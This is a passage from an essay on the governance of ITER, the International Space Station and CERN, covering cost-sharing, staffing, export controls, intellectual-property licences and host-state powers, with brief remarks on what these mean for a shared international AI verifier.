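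The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reports that both were above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, so ITER was slightly ahead of schedule and slightly under budget. On 25 and 26 November 2026, workers installed the seventh of the nine modules, lowering about 1,100 tonnes between two neighbours with as little as 48 mm of clearance. CHIP puts assembly about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule and expects the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027. The dates of 2034 and 2039 have not changed. This is good progress, but ITER is measuring it against a plan drawn up after the worst problems had already occurred.

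### Late parts and missing money

Europe, the largest contributor, was also the slowest to deliver its vacuum vessel sectors. Its first arrived in 2024, when South Korea was finishing its fourth, and its last in October 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported. A Member cannot easily punish another for late delivery, because holding back its own parts would delay a machine it is also paying for.

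Legislatures can also withhold money. In December 2007 the US Congress cut the American contribution for the following year from the requested $160 million to less than $11 million. The United States stayed in the project, and later budgets restored the funding. After the Council accepted the 2016 schedule, budget authorities in some Member countries still had to approve it.

By November 2024, all Members were meeting their commitments in kind and in cash, according to the ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council Meeting* (2024). They included Russia, which continued its deliveries after 2022. The Council is made up of the Members themselves, so its statement is weak evidence that every payment was complete and on time.

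### The space station's barter

The ISS partners avoided ITER's elaborate pricing because they did not try to add up their contributions. Under Article 15 of the Intergovernmental Agreement, each Partner bears the cost of its own responsibilities. A Partner that supplies modules and keeps them working gets rights to use the station in return, and it may barter or sell those rights. Partners that supply basic services, such as power, receive a fixed share of the use of certain laboratories.

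Some costs belong to the station as a whole, and the Partners share these "on an equitable basis". They also agree to keep payments between them to a minimum, and barter is one way to do this. Europe, for example, covered much of its share of the common costs by flying cargo ships to the station. It also built two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for the launch of its Columbus laboratory on the Space Shuttle.

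The same article has an escape clause that makes every financial obligation depend on "the availability of appropriated funds". A government must make its best efforts to obtain the money. If it fails, its space agency must notify and consult the others, but the agreement specifies no penalty. The drafters had little room to ask for more, since the US Congress would not have let a treaty commit its future budgets, but the clause left the other Partners exposed if one of them ran out of money.

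Different partners paid for the station's first two Russian-built modules. NASA paid for Zarya, which provided power and propulsion in the early months. The Khrunichev factory in Moscow built it under a contract with Boeing worth roughly $200 million, and the United States owns it. Zarya launched in November 1998, about a year late.

Russia was to pay for the next module, Zvezda, which contained the first living quarters and the engines that would keep the station in orbit. The Russian government, during a financial crisis, did not pay its contractors on time. Two Proton rocket failures in 1999 caused further delay. Zvezda was due in April 1998 but flew in July 2000, and no crew could live on the station until it arrived.

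NASA tried two remedies. In 1998 it gave the Russian agency $60 million, which helped Russia finish the Zvezda module. Officially, the money was for extra research time and storage space on the station. NASA also had the US Naval Research Laboratory prepare an Interim Control Module, which could have held the station in orbit but had no room for a crew. NASA put it into storage after Zvezda docked. American auditors estimated the total cost of guarding against Russian shortfalls at more than $1 billion.

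The rule that each partner pays its own way did not protect the United States from Russia's lack of money. Zvezda was on the critical path, so any delay to it delayed everything after it. A partner that depends on such a part has to keep a substitute ready or be willing to pay for the original, and NASA did both.

### Cash at CERN

CERN's member states pay in money, on a scale based on their average national income over recent years. The Council may make allowances for special circumstances. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. CERN can then buy from whichever company makes the best offer, although it tries to spread contracts among its members.

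This gives CERN a budget that outsiders can understand and a single management responsible for any overrun. In 2001, CERN found that the Large Hadron Collider would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned. It cut other research, borrowed money and extended the schedule, without having to determine which government was at fault.

Even CERN relies partly on contributed components. Institutes supply many parts of its detectors, and non-members including the United States and Russia built components for the collider, so the end of cooperation with Russia later cost CERN money. CERN's common fund works well, but the states that pay into it are mostly allies and neighbours, so its success does not show that Washington, Moscow and Beijing would pay into one.

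### Is payment in kind wasteful?

Paying for ITER in components is inefficient in several ways. Korean and European companies each had to learn to make the same kind of vessel sector. Members bought mainly from their own industries, so a better firm elsewhere had little chance of winning the work. The ITER Organization had to assemble parts from companies it had not hired and could not dismiss. It acknowledged some of this in a 2024 statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, saying that contributions from every Member to a single machine "add further complexity".

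Payment in kind can't fairly be blamed for every defect, since chloride can stay behind in a weld under an ordinary cash contract too. The ITER Organization's *Component repair* quotes Barabaschi as saying that "such things happen" with components nobody has made before, and he had seen worse. Payment in kind probably did more harm afterwards, when the people who had to repair the parts were not the ones who had ordered them.

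Defenders of paying in components argue that ITER would not exist without it, and they are probably right. Governments joined to build up their own industries, and it is hard to see Congress or the Russian finance ministry paying billions into a fund that the other could help to spend. But the Members could have spent most of the money at home without dividing the vessel between two continents or starting to assemble modules before they had explained a leak.

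## Who works there, and whom do they answer to?

ITER's Members can contribute part of their share by lending it staff instead of sending parts, but they rarely do. ITER employs almost all of its staff directly, and they may not take orders from any government. On the International Space Station, each crew member works for a national space agency and stays under their own country's law.

### ITER's international staff

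Under Article 7 of the ITER treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, staff may not seek or take instructions from a government, and the Members promise not to try to influence them. The director-general manages the staff and appoints them for terms of up to five years.

The wording is almost the same as that of Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, a rule that rival powers have disputed before. In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the UN secretary-general with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states. He later told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. His plan failed, but his objection was serious. An ITER engineer who expects to return to a laboratory in Moscow or Hefei when her contract ends has good reason to stay on friendly terms with that laboratory.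 Article 7 sets no penalty for a government that pressures her.

ITER's negotiators had planned for many more staff on loan than it has now. Under their draft staff regulations, only about half the staff would be direct employees, according to the European Commission. The ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026) counts five staff on loan among 1,092 at the end of 2025. Institutes in the Members' countries also assign "project associates", who are not ITER staff, to ITER for up to six years. The report counts 219 of them, of whom India supplied 152 and the United States none.

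### Shares of the staff and shares of the cost

Article 7 requires the director-general to choose staff for their qualifications but also to aim for "an adequate distribution of posts" that reflects what each Member contributes. The treaty does not define "adequate" or give any percentages, so the distribution is a loose target. ITER would be far from meeting a quota based on cost.

The table compares each Member's share of the construction cost with the staff figures in the 2025 report and in the ITER Organization's *2022 Report on Human Resources* (2023).

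| Member | Share of construction cost | Share of staff, end of 2022 | Share of staff, end of 2025 | Posts above or below cost share, 2025 | Share of staff and project associates together, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 69.0% | 62.6% | +188 | 54.1% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 7.2% | 9.4% | +4 | 9.1% |
| China | 9.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% | +1 | 8.8% |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.7% | −26 | 6.0% |
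| Japan | 9.1% | 3.6% | 5.3% | −41 | 4.8% |
| United States | 9.1% | 3.4% | 3.8% | −57 | 3.2% |
| India | 9.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% | −80 | 13.0% |

If posts were divided by share of the cost, Europe's five-elevenths would give it about 496 of the 1,092 posts, but it has 684. The total also includes a few staff from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Europe's surplus probably comes mainly from the site's location in Provence. A French or Italian engineer can take a job there without moving a family to another continent. Europeans sent in 63 per cent of the applications in 2025, almost exactly their share of the staff. In 2022 the ITER Organization also blamed higher departure rates among staff from outside the European Union, which cancelled out its efforts to recruit more of them.

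Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general in late 2022, made a priority of attracting and keeping staff from under-represented Members. ITER simplified its recruitment and improved benefits for expatriates. The share of new hires from outside Europe rose from 42 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. In 2025 ITER hired 18 of about 2,150 European applicants and 40 of about 1,240 others, so an applicant from outside Europe was nearly four times as likely to get a job. The non-European applicants may have been stronger, which would explain some of the difference, but nationality probably played a part too.

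Even so, the overall balance is shifting slowly. The six other Members' combined share of the staff grew by 5.4 percentage points in three years but is still 18 points below their share of the cost. At that pace, they would need another ten years to close the gap. Europe's share of the staff fell slightly faster, but part of the fall seems to have come from ITER moving British staff into a separate category in 2023.

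Russia's share of ITER's staff has grown since it invaded Ukraine. It had about 77 people there at the end of 2022 and 103 at the end of 2025, slightly more than its contribution would justify. During the same period, hundreds of scientists from Russian institutes lost access to CERN. Turnover among ITER's Russian staff stayed below 2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, perhaps because few other jobs in Europe are now open to them.

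India has the fewest staff, and in 2025 six of them left and no Indians joined. If project associates are counted too, however, India has the largest group after Europe. Its government has many people in the project, but most of them belong to Indian institutes and will presumably return to them. In practice, India's contingent is closer to the space station's model than to Article 7.

Japan has 58 people at ITER, although its contribution alone would justify about 99 and Europe promised it extra posts twenty years ago in the bargain over the site. The promise seems to have done little good because few people from Japan want to work there.

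### The top posts

Governments care most about the senior jobs. Any Member can block the appointment of a director-general, who serves five years and may receive one extension of up to five more. Every director-general so far has come from Europe or Japan, the two sides in the quarrel over the site. The first two, Kaname Ikeda and Osamu Motojima, were Japanese. Bernard Bigot, who followed in 2015, was French, and Barabaschi is Italian.

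Ikeda began with seven deputies, drawn from every Member except his own. This gave each government someone in senior management, but the seven best candidates are unlikely to have been spread so evenly among the Members.

The treaty provides for an outside assessor to examine ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, led the 2013 assessment, which recommended an earlier change of director-general and fewer senior managers. Bigot took over some months before Motojima's term was due to end. By 2024 ITER had only two deputy directors-general, one Japanese and one Chinese (ITER Organization, 2025). A smaller top team can probably decide faster, but this one left India, South Korea, Russia and the United States with nobody at that level.

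### The station's crew

Astronauts on the space station work for the agencies that send them, which pay their salaries and medical costs, rather than for an international staff. Article 11 of the Intergovernmental Agreement, published in the US Department of State's *Space Station* (1998), gives each Partner the right to provide qualified crew "on an equitable basis". Article 22 gives each Partner criminal jurisdiction over its nationals. If a Russian injured an American on board, Russia would have the first right to prosecute. The United States could prosecute only if Russia agreed or failed to give an assurance within 90 days that it would bring the case itself.

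NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Russian Space Agency gave each agency half the places on the station while it had a crew of three, averaged over several crews. Once the crew grew to seven, Russia would have three places, and the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada would share the other four. NASA never built the living quarters that the plan for seven depended on, but the crew reached that size in 2020, after SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying people.

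Each space agency proposes its own candidates for the ISS crew, and a joint panel checks them against common standards. In orbit, the crew work mainly in English and follow a single timetable under one commander, so a Russian commander can give orders to an American. Because of this, every Partner must approve a code of conduct, with a chain of command and disciplinary rules, before it may send anyone.

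### Training and liaison

Crews train in both countries. Under the memorandum, NASA and the Russian agency waive training fees for each other's crew and give each other's trainees access to the facilities they need, including those of contractors. The Russian agency also keeps liaison staff at NASA's station office in Houston, and NASA keeps liaison staff in Moscow. They answer to the agency that sent them. Their job is to explain each side to the other, and they presumably also report home on what they see.

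All of them need visas. Article 18 of the treaty requires each government to help the others' people enter and live in its territory, but only "subject to its laws and regulations". In January 2022 Roscosmos said the United States had refused a visa to Nikolai Chub, a cosmonaut who was due to train in Houston. He eventually flew to the station in September 2023, but a government that wants to delay someone for political reasons can easily do so.

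### Swapping seats

After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had no way to launch its own astronauts for nine years and bought seats on the Russian Soyuz. The last seat cost about $90 million. Once Crew Dragon was flying, NASA preferred to exchange seats, and it signed an agreement to do so with Roscosmos in July 2022, five months into the war in Ukraine. For each American who flies on a Soyuz, a Russian flies on an American spacecraft, and neither agency pays the other. Frank Rubio of NASA flew on a Soyuz that September, and the cosmonaut Anna Kikina flew on a Crew Dragon two weeks later.

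The exchange protects against a fault that grounds one type of spacecraft. If each country flew only on its own spacecraft, such a fault could leave half the station without the specialists who run it.

Two emergencies have since shown why this matters. In December 2022 the Soyuz that had brought Rubio leaked its coolant while docked. NASA moved his seat liner into a Crew Dragon so he could escape in an emergency, and Russia sent up an empty Soyuz to replace the damaged one. In January 2026 NASA brought a four-person crew home early because one of them had a medical problem. Two Russians and the American Chris Williams, who had arrived on a Soyuz, stayed behind. Without the exchange, NASA would have had nobody on board.

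When Russia extended its commitment to the ISS in July 2026, it also agreed to continue the seat swaps through 2030. Both sides keep the swaps going because stopping would make their own segments harder to protect.

### What each side learns

People working inside a partner's programme can notice trouble before it appears in an official report. Months before the Russian agency admits that a module will be late, a liaison officer in Moscow may hear that a factory has not received its money. People in these posts also pick up tacit knowledge, the skills that experts cannot fully write down. For about twenty years, Western laboratories failed to match Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. The sociologist Harry Collins found that a group in Glasgow succeeded only after its members and physicists from Moscow worked in each other's laboratories.

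In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that T-3, a fusion machine in Moscow of the same basic type as ITER, had heated plasma to about ten million degrees. Many Western physicists did not believe them. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, invited a British team to bring its own laser equipment to Moscow, and in 1969 the team confirmed the temperature. Western scientists accepted the Soviet figures only after people they trusted had made the measurement themselves, and American laboratories soon began building similar machines.

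The same access can help a spy. The East–West institute IIASA had several espionage cases. In December 2025 Roscosmos took a cosmonaut off an upcoming Crew Dragon flight. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider reported that he had photographed confidential SpaceX material during training, while Roscosmos said only that he had moved to another job. Whether or not the report was right, training on a partner's spacecraft gives a person the chance to collect such material. Spying by staff is a smaller risk at ITER, because every Member already has a right to the project's results.

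The choice between the two models would be harder for an AI verifier. Article 7 is meant to stop governments from steering the people who run a shared machine, and a verifier's operators would need that protection. But the British physicists were convincing in 1969 because they were not neutral. A government deciding whether to trust a verifier would want its own engineers to be present while others trained and tested it, and to report back.

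## What may partners withhold from one another?

The partner governments never promised to share all their technology, though engineers posted to a partner's country may see a good deal of it. The space station and ITER treaties let a government refuse to send data or equipment if its export laws forbid it. CERN's founding convention has no article on export control, so it leaves national export laws in force too.

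This exception is wider than it looks, because the government that relies on it also writes the law. If Congress tightens American export rules, NASA has to share less with Roscosmos, even if the treaty stays the same. Neither the ISS treaty nor the ITER treaty limits how much a government can withhold in this way.

### The space station's rules on data

Article 19 of the Intergovernmental Agreement, as printed in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen, first requires each Partner to transfer the technical data and goods needed for its agency to meet its responsibilities. But both sides must agree that a transfer is necessary, and no state has to break its own law. The other conditions depend on what is being sent.

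| What is sent | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Data for interfaces, integration and safety | Normally no restrictions under the treaty |
| Detailed design, manufacturing and processing data, and related software, if needed for those purposes | The sender may mark them as export-controlled or proprietary |
| Classified data or goods | Both sides must agree to the transfer, and the sender may insist on a security agreement first |
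| Data and goods exchanged between companies | Governments encourage the exchange, but national law applies |

Suppose a Russian module draws power from the American segment. NASA's engineers need to know what voltage the module accepts and what happens if it short-circuits, and Russia would normally give them this information without restriction. If they can't judge the fire risk without the design of a circuit board, Russia should supply that too, but may mark the design to restrict its use. The marking can limit NASA to using the design for station work and forbid NASA to show it to anyone but its contractors without Russia's written permission. These duties continue even if a state leaves the agreement.

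The treaty normally exempts interface data from its own markings, but an American engineer may still need a licence to send a Russian colleague a drawing of a connector. NASA's *Pressurized Payloads Interface Requirements Document* (2018), which covers how experiments connect to the station, carries a notice that US export law applies to it and that it may be used only for duties under the Intergovernmental Agreement.

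The treaty does restrict national secrecy law in one narrow case. If a foreigner invents something aboard an American module, the United States may not use its secrecy rules to stop that person from filing for a patent in another Partner State, as long as that state protects secret patent applications.

*A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, by the European Space Agency lawyers Ferrazzani and Farand, helps explain why the drafters did not go further. The United States joined through an executive agreement, which needed no Senate vote, but every clause had to comply with existing American law. A clause overriding export controls would have required new legislation.

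### ITER's licences

The ITER treaty contains almost the same exception. Under Article 20(5), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, no Member has to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its national export laws. Members may use what they receive from the project only for peaceful purposes. They may still use technology they developed independently for any purpose, so working on ITER does not prevent a Member from using its own magnets or lasers for military purposes.

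ITER's treaty also has a detailed annex on intellectual property, which distinguishes background property from generated property. Background property is what a Member or its contractor had before the treaty or developed outside the project. Generated property is what they create while working on ITER. The other Members' rights depend on the kind of property and what they want to do with it.

| | Publicly funded fusion research | Commercial fusion |
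|---|---|---|
| Generated property | Free, irrevocable licence for every Member | Licence on terms at least as good as the owner offers others |
| Background property that is not confidential, if a delivered part contains it and ITER needs it | Free, irrevocable licence for every Member | Best efforts to license it, or to make the part available, on reasonable terms |
| Background trade secrets, under the same conditions | Best efforts to sell a licence or the finished part | Best efforts to license them, or to make the part available, on reasonable terms |

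The ITER Organization also gets a free licence to use trade secrets to build, run and repair the reactor, but it must keep them confidential and pay for any damage caused by misusing them.

Suppose a Japanese company makes a coil for ITER using a secret heat treatment it has relied on for years, and invents a better winding tool while doing the job. Public fusion laboratories in China may use the new tool without paying, but they have no right to the recipe for the heat treatment. Japan must try to sell them either a licence or a finished coil, and selling the coil lets the company keep its secret.

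Members are therefore entitled to the knowledge the project creates, but not to everything their partners knew when they joined. The two may be hard to tell apart. A company has an obvious reason to claim that a valuable idea is older than its ITER contract, and the other Members would have trouble proving otherwise. The annex requires each Member to identify its contractors' background property in good time, which should prevent some of these arguments. Licences survive a Member's withdrawal, so a government that leaves can't take back what it has already shared.

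### Joining Zarya to an American adapter

The space station partners dealt with secrecy largely through engineering. Where two partners' hardware meets, they write an interface control document, which specifies the connection but need not reveal how either side's equipment works inside. Under NASA's memorandum with the Russian agency, the two agencies jointly write and sign these documents, and any change has to go through the Space Station Control Board.

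The first such connection in orbit joined Zarya, the module built in Moscow, to an American adapter called PMA-1, a short tunnel attached to the American module Unity. According to Defense Media Network, Zarya's design goes back to Almaz, a Soviet military space station from the 1960s. NASA lists the interface control document for the joint as SSP 42121, in two parts. Two other adapters used the same type of docking system, and NASA's *Space Station Program Androgynous Peripheral Assembly System to Pressurized Mating Adapter* (1998) covers their structural, electrical, environmental, communications and data requirements. Broadly, such a document specifies where the parts touch, what loads they must bear, and what power and signals pass between them.

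The Russian company Energia designed the docking system that joins Zarya to the adapter. According to NASA (2000), a ring extends from one side, catches an identical device on the other, lines the two up and pulls them together. Then 24 hooks close and form an airtight seal. Because both sides used the same design, the engineers did not have to make an American mechanism fit a Russian one. The American builders still had to attach a Russian device to their own tunnel. To do that, they needed to know its dimensions and the forces it would exert, but not how Energia made it.

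There does not seem to be a public list of what the Russian factories withheld, but the rules allowed them to withhold a lot. NASA and the Russian agency agreed on only a "minimum set" of specifications and standards for the Russian segment in a joint document (NASA 2000). The Russian agency wrote the specifications for its own hardware, within a joint specification for the whole segment. NASA probably knew more about Zarya than about Zvezda, because it was paying for Zarya and was responsible for its ground tests.

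Unity and Zarya were never joined on the ground, so the joint was first fully tested when it was used in orbit. Each agency had to test its side of an interface, let the other's representatives attend where necessary, and hand over the test procedures and results on request. Unity launched from Florida in December 1998, two weeks after Zarya, on a Space Shuttle commanded by Bob Cabana, who later described the dispute over the air leak. On 6 December his crew caught Zarya with the Shuttle's robotic arm and docked it to the adapter. Spacewalkers then connected the power and data cables.

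Testing can force a partner to reveal something it might prefer to keep private. Before American and Soviet spacecraft docked in the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, NASA's engineers realised that the pins and sockets where the two docking systems met might bind. This could overload a cable inside the American mechanism and leave it unable to dock. NASA wanted to change the pins and sockets. To justify the change, Glynn Lunney, its technical director for the mission, had to describe the weakness in his own side's equipment in a telex to his Soviet counterpart, Konstantin Bushuyev. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the mission, Bushuyev would have been very hard to persuade if the Soviet docking engineer Vladimir Syromyatnikov had not understood the problem.

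NASA later called the management, design and testing of interfaces one of the station's true successes. The partners used published standards where they existed, including an American military standard for data links. An engineer can follow a published standard without learning anything new about the partner's hardware.

The method's weakness is that partners learn how a module behaves where it connects to their own, but little about what is happening inside it. The leak in Zvezda's tunnel was inside the Russian module, and NASA's engineers had to argue about metal they had not made. The problem would be worse for an AI verifier, because a suspicious government would most want to examine the part that is hidden.

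### What licensing cost the engineers

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require American companies to get a State Department licence before exporting military technology. Sending a drawing or explaining a design to a foreigner counts as an export. Much of the station's hardware fell under less strict rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but ITAR covered enough of it to cause problems.

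In the ISS Multilateral Coordination Board's *International Space Station Lessons Learned as Applied to Exploration* (2009), all five agencies describe trouble with export controls. Every partner had difficulty getting ITAR-controlled data from NASA's contractors. When partners bought components from abroad, the export controls of several countries also held up the technical information that went with them. This delayed work and raised development costs. The agencies blamed "broad-brush classifications" and wanted governments to control only the items that needed protection.

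They also ran into many obstacles when transferring technical information about common interfaces. This is the most revealing complaint, because Article 19 was supposed to make interface data the easiest to share.

The agencies gave no figures for how much time or money the licensing took. They did say that disruptions to national budgets were a significant factor in the station's late completion. Export controls were probably a smaller cause. NASA also signed the report, so the complaints about American rules did not come only from the foreign partners.

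Outside critics were harsher. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009) called the policy "deeply flawed" and its licensing process cumbersome and ambiguous. Sundahl (2009), in *Bigelow Aerospace's Commodity Jurisdiction Request under ITAR*, gives the example of Bigelow Aerospace, an American company that planned a private space station. Until the State Department eased its position in April 2009, the mere presence of a foreigner on board would have counted as an export of space technology and required a licence.

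Members of Congress had the opposite worry and questioned how well NASA protected the technology it exported for the station. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the US government's auditors, then reviewed NASA's export licences. NASA planned to export encryption technology, which partners needed to send secure commands. In 2014, the United States relaxed its rules by moving most commercial satellites and many of their parts from the arms list to the dual-use list. In October 2024, it relaxed them again for some spacecraft exports to close allies.

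### Paying Russia

Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act in 2000, after reports that Russian organisations were helping Iran to develop missiles. With limited exceptions, the law barred NASA from making new payments, in cash or in kind, to the Russian space agency for station work. The ban would end only if the president certified that Russia was committed to preventing such help and that no organisation under its space agency had given any during the previous year.

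Congress was using NASA's money as leverage over Russian policy on Iran, not to protect secrets, and it lost that leverage when NASA needed Russia more. After the Shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, only Soyuz carried crews to the station for more than two years. Russia's obligation to provide Soyuz seats for American astronauts was due to end in 2006. No president had made the certification, so NASA faced losing access to the spacecraft it depended on.

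In November 2005 Congress let NASA buy what it needed until the end of 2011, and later extended the exception to mid-2016 and then to the end of 2020. NASA eventually spent about $3.9 billion on some 70 Soyuz seats. The restriction otherwise remained in the law, which Congress broadened to cover Syria and North Korea. NASA (2010) listed the law among the main export-control laws that people proposing new missions had to consider.

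### Keeping China out

Congress went further with China. In April 2011, it forbade NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites, unless another law specifically allowed it. Congress has renewed the rule, known as the Wolf Amendment after Frank Wolf, the congressman behind it, in its annual spending laws ever since.

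Later versions let NASA go ahead with an activity if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology to China and involves no Chinese officials implicated in human rights abuses. The law does not forbid multilateral projects, but it has made NASA staff cautious. In 2013 they turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets, and NASA reversed the decision only after Wolf said its staff had misread the law. In September 2025, NASA confirmed that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its facilities and computer networks, even if they held valid American visas.

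China built its own station, Tiangong, launching the core module in April 2021 and completing the three-module station in late 2022. In 1992, before the American ban, Chinese leaders had already approved a crewed programme with a space station as its goal, so the ban probably didn't cause China to build one. But it removed whatever chance remained of bringing China into the ISS. China is now choosing its own partners, and in February 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts for Tiangong.

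The United States has meanwhile been building ITER with China, and the treaty's licences apply to both countries. American policy towards China has therefore depended heavily on the field and the agency involved.

### Fewer complaints at ITER and CERN

Unlike the station partners, ITER's Members have not published a joint report on their export-control troubles, so it is harder to judge how much the rules have hindered them. The licences in the intellectual property annex probably prevent some disputes. For Russian components, sanctions and the exemptions from them have probably mattered more since 2022 than ordinary export licensing.

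CERN has less to keep secret. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. European and American export laws usually exempt published information and basic research, so physicists at CERN can discuss most of their work freely.

That exemption does not cover equipment. European rules control chips designed to withstand a radiation dose of 5,000 grays or more, because satellites and nuclear weapons need them. Physicists designed the innermost chips for the Large Hadron Collider's upgraded detectors to survive about a thousand times that dose. An institute may need a licence to send these chips outside the European Union, even if they will be used only to study particles.

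### Did the controls make cooperation possible?

Critics of export controls can cite the station partners' own report that the controls added cost and delay and made even information about shared connections hard to transfer. On this view, the partners built the station despite the rules.

Defenders reply that, despite the delays, there would have been no agreement without the controls. Congress worried about NASA's safeguards even with licensing in place, and would hardly have accepted a treaty that required NASA to give Russia whatever its engineers asked for. Ferrazzani and Farand's account of the negotiations supports this view. The history also suggests that the clause was not designed with Russia in mind, because space agencies have used its provisions on data and goods since 1988, when the station's only partners were American allies. Allies therefore wanted this protection from each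 other too.

The defenders are probably right about the exception in Article 19, but that does not justify how the United States applied its export law. A government could have kept the right to refuse and still let engineers exchange drawings of a connector without delay. The partners asked for narrower export controls and workable procedures at the start of a project, not for an end to the controls.

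China's exclusion also weakens the claim that controls make cooperation politically possible. An agreement with China could have contained every protection in Article 19, including the right to refuse any transfer that American law forbids. But Congress barred NASA from bilateral cooperation with China, with only narrow exceptions, apparently because it considered cooperation too risky even with these protections.

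## What power does the host state have?

Any partner can put pressure on the others by refusing to export its technology. The host state can also refuse visas, close roads or cut off the electricity, because the facility stands on its territory. The other governments therefore want written promises of non-interference before they pay for anything there.

An international organisation usually gets these promises in a headquarters agreement, a treaty between itself and the host. ITER needed one because Euratom, not France, is a party to its founding treaty. According to the ITER Organization, France and ITER signed the agreement in November 2007, and it took effect in April 2008 after the French parliament approved it. The agreement made ITER's privileges and immunities, meaning its exemptions from national courts, taxes and controls, part of French law.

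### What ITER is promised

Six of ITER's seven Members had already agreed on the main privileges in a separate treaty, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reprints.

| Subject | What ITER or its staff receive | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and archives | Both are inviolable, so the authorities may not enter or search them without consent | ITER must cooperate with the authorities on justice, policing, safety and labour inspection |
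| Courts | Immunity from lawsuits and from seizure of property | Traffic accidents, arbitration awards and some debts owed by staff |
| Taxes and customs | No direct taxes, and no duties on goods for official work | Safety and export-control laws still apply to the goods |
| Messages | No censorship of official communications | None stated |
| Staff | Help with entry and residence, and lasting immunity for official acts | A state need not give its own nationals every privilege, such as exemption from military service |

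The privileges exist to protect the organisation's independence, so the organisation can waive them. Suppose French prosecutors accuse an ITER manager of steering a contract to a friend, and the manager claims immunity because awarding contracts was part of the job. The ITER Council must waive the immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm ITER or its Members. But the Council must agree unanimously, so the manager's own government could block the waiver.

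The United States did not sign the ITER treaty on privileges and immunities. It grants them under its own International Organizations Immunities Act, which allows the president to withdraw them. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the act gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, so people can sue them over some commercial dealings. These limits hardly affect ITER because its reactor is in France, but they would matter to China if a shared AI verifier were in Virginia.

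### What France keeps

Article 14 of the ITER treaty requires the organisation to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, health, the environment and protection against malicious acts. Under Article 12, the organisation's immunity does not lessen that duty. The rule that staff take no instructions from governments applies only "without prejudice to Article 14" (Official Journal of the European Union). Because Euratom must agree to any Council decision on these subjects, the other six Members cannot vote to waive the need for a French licence.

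France classifies ITER as basic nuclear installation number 174. Government inspectors visited the nominally inviolable site five times in 2025. French law also requires ITER to publish a yearly safety report, on which a local commission gives an opinion, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026).

France can change the laws that ITER must obey, because the treaty does not limit them to French law as it stood in 2006. A similar clause would be risky for an AI verifier, because the host state could pass a law requiring safety inspections of advanced AI systems, and the state's inspectors could then demand to examine the model.

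### The regulator stops assembly

The French nuclear regulator controls ITER's construction through hold points, stages that ITER may not begin without the regulator's approval. The regulator was called ASN until 2025, when it merged with the state's radiation-safety institute to become ASNR. On 1 February 2021 ITER asked ASN for permission to start assembling the reactor inside its cryostat, the steel vacuum casing around the machine, and ASN had a year to decide.

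A week before the deadline, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, wrote that assembly could not begin. He gave several reasons in ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022):

- ITER planned to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than the limit used in designing the installation. Its radiation maps did not properly allow for the way neutrons gradually make materials radioactive, so they did not show that workers would be safe.
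- The design of the radiation shielding was unfinished, and shielding is heavy. ITER's model of the building left out recent changes in weight, an extreme earthquake and damage already found, including places where the concrete base had come away from its earthquake bearings.
- ITER had reported large uncertainties about the radioactive material that an accident could set loose.
- The first two sectors of the vacuum vessel had the wrong dimensions, so ITER could not be sure that its methods for welding them and checking the welds would work.

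The first two problems conflict because ITER could protect workers with more concrete and steel, but the base would have to carry the extra weight. ASN had let ITER pour that part of the base in 2014 on condition that it later proved the loads would not be excessive. Doroszczuk now wanted a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, followed by a complete new application. Meanwhile, he urged ITER to avoid any work on the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse.

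ITER played down the letter. In *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022), Gilles Perrier, then ITER's head of safety and quality, described such holds as a customary part of nuclear regulation. He expected to send the main answers by the middle of the year and reported no effect on the schedule. He also interpreted the hold narrowly, as a ban on welding the first two sectors together. ITER went ahead and lowered its first module, which contained one of the misshapen sectors, into the pit in May 2022.

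Doroszczuk's caution looks sensible in hindsight, although he did not mention the cracked cooling pipes that forced ITER to remove the module. In its annual report for 2022, ASN criticised a "lack of safety culture" in how ITER handled some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sectors.

ASNR had not lifted the hold by the end of 2025, almost four years after the letter. Three of the nine vessel sectors were in the pit by then. ASNR recorded this without objection, so it seems to have accepted ITER's view that positioning them was allowed. ITER planned to apply in 2026 for permission to assemble the vessel. It had found it difficult to prove in advance that the reactor would be safe throughout its life, so it proposed to make its case in stages, using what it learned in one phase of operation to justify the next.

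ASNR has accommodated ITER on other points. In April 2026 it exempted the vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment, because magnetic forces, not cooling-water pressure, determine how strong the vessel has to be. The ITER Organization welcomed the exemption as a step towards rules designed for fusion machines in *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026).

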